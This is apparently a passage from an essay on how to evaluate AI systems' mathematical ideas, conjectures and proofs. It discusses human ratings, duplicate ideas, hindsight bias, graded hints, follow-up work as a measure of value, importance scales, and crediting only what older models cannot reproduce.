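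A tester could do the same with mathematical techniques and objects, using old papers to predict newer ones. Unlike a comparison with a single hidden theorem, this test would reward a system for getting ahead of the field. But 9,547 of the 10,000 combinations in the second list counted as misses, and some of them may be good ideas that nobody has tried. Others may be missing from the literature because specialists know they don't work.

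The human ratings were less informative. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up every combination, and ten people rated ten ideas from each method. Ideas from the new method and from Claude's own choices both averaged 4.03, random combinations 3.75, and Gemini's choices 3.68. Random combinations scored almost as well as deliberate ones, so the raters may have been responding largely to Claude's writing. When comparing research reports, an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The comparisons covered only ten pairs of reports, so they are weak evidence that the judge was better than an expert.

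Grading ideas one at a time also misses repetition. A model that produced 300 versions of the same good conjecture would score very well if graders saw each version separately. When Artiles and colleagues asked Claude for 300 combinations in separate requests, they got the equivalent of about 56 distinct ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares whole collections of ideas for this reason.

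### Hindsight and unfamiliarity

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think something was predictable after learning it. It is a particular problem for graders of mathematics, because a good proof makes its conclusion seem inevitable. Someone who first learns about the cap-set problem from Tao's version of the solution might think the argument is obvious, although specialists had long missed it.

Graders can make the opposite mistake when a proof uses literature they don't know. Specialists in networks might see Gemini's use of Kirszbraun's theorem as a brilliant leap, though it might seem routine to a geometer who uses the theorem regularly. AI systems can draw on nearly every field, so few graders will recognise everything the systems use. The two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different proofs.

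To guard against both, specialists could list the approaches they think might work before seeing a proof, and give each a probability. The approaches have to be specific, since "a clever use of polynomials" would describe many different proofs in combinatorics. If the specialists gave the successful approach a 30% chance, they shouldn't later call it astonishing, and if none of them listed it, they can't easily call it obvious. First Proof's contributors did something similar when they recorded what was new in their own arguments.

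Hiding the author's identity keeps graders' enthusiasm for AI, or dislike of it, out of the grades. Graders may still recognise a model's style. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that, for this reason, the 2024 comparison of research ideas put them all into one style before reviewers saw them. Hiding the author is impossible for a proof that has been in the news, and it doesn't prevent hindsight from affecting the grades.

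Graders should also see human work from the same field, at the same level of detail and selected just as strictly. If a tester picks a model's best conjecture out of 200, graders should compare it with the best from a similarly large collection of human conjectures.

The most direct remedy is to measure the smallest hint that an expert needs, instead of asking the expert to guess after reading the proof. For the cap-set problem, a tester could have given specialists these hints one at a time:

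1. The true bound is at most cⁿ for some c below 3.
2. Use polynomials instead of Fourier analysis.
3. Write the condition for a line as a polynomial, and count its low-degree terms.

The score is the number of the first hint that leads to a proof within, say, two days. The idea was easy to find if most specialists succeed after the first hint, but not if most still fail after the third. The test is hard to run because it needs specialists who haven't seen the proof, and each of them can take it only once per problem. Older AI models could replace them more easily, provided that their training ended before the proof appeared, but what is hard for those models may not be hard for people.

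### Waiting to see what others do with it

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that an AI's proof has value only insofar as it stimulates other mathematicians. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, shares Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, and calls theorems and proofs its countable residue. On either view, the grade that best reflects the value of a piece of work is whether others later use it. Polished writing alone is unlikely to lead to such use, because people have to get something out of the work.

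But the grade comes very late. In the case of moonshine, twenty years passed between McKay's observation and Borcherds's Fields Medal. A developer can't wait that long to find out whether a model has good judgement. Counting citations after a year or two would favour topics that many people already work on. Artiles and colleagues make the same point about their one-year test, since unusual directions may take longer to catch on.

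AI is also changing which results get followed up. A follow-up paper used to take weeks of work, so it was decent evidence that its author valued the original result. Now an agent can extend a result in an afternoon, so the number of follow-ups may mostly show how easy the result is to extend. A company could have its agents write papers that build on its own model's theorems. When students ask a model what to work on, its taste also influences which results get followed up, and testers would use that record to grade the model's taste.

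Testers could count only follow-up work whose topic an unconnected person chose, though that would be hard to verify. A better approach would be to take 100 conjectures that experts rate as equally promising, publicise a random half of them, and compare how much work each half attracts over the next few years. The difference would show how much of a conjecture's apparent success comes from publicity alone.

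### Scoring importance, and subtracting what AI can do

Some people would rather score importance now, using well-known problems as reference points. One public catalogue of problems solved with AI's help uses a scale on which the Riemann hypothesis is 100, the Jacobian conjecture 65, the unit distance conjecture 40 and a typical numbered Erdős problem 10. The score reflects how much mathematicians cared about the problem just before it was solved, so excitement about the solution doesn't affect it.

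Fixed points help different raters use the numbers in the same way, but they don't make the scores additive, so ten typical Erdős problems are not worth one Riemann hypothesis. The scale also grades the problem rather than the proof, so a high grade doesn't show that the proof contains a new idea. It would be especially unsuitable for grading conjectures, because it puts machine-generated ones at 5. TxGraffiti's conjecture about zero forcing would start near the bottom because a program proposed it, even though experts have worked on it. For grading conjectures, the fixed points should be recent conjectures of varying quality, and the raters shouldn't know which ones came from a machine.

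Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes grading human mathematicians' papers by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, and giving credit for what is left. This might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. Nobody can reliably detect AI use from a paper's style, so Guo would apply the same standard to every paper. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) also recommends that mathematicians give more weight to choosing questions and turning the answers into shared understanding.

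Guo's method would handle a case like Bessis's theorem about Garside categories well. A tool could probably supply the short proof, so nearly all the credit would go to the definitions. But the standard must specify how many attempts count as "can reproduce", because a system that finds a proof once in 300 attempts will usually fail on any single attempt. The tools must not have had access to the paper. The standard must also set a cutoff date for the tools, or a paper's grade would fall every time a company released a better model.

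Guo aims to measure human contributions, but a tester could adapt the method to AI. The tester would give an older model the same problem, literature and number of tokens as the new one, and credit the new model only with what the older one can't do. If the older model finds the same proof, the proof is no evidence that the new model has better judgement. If it fails, the tester could add hints until it succeeds, and those hints would show what the new model had to supply for itself.
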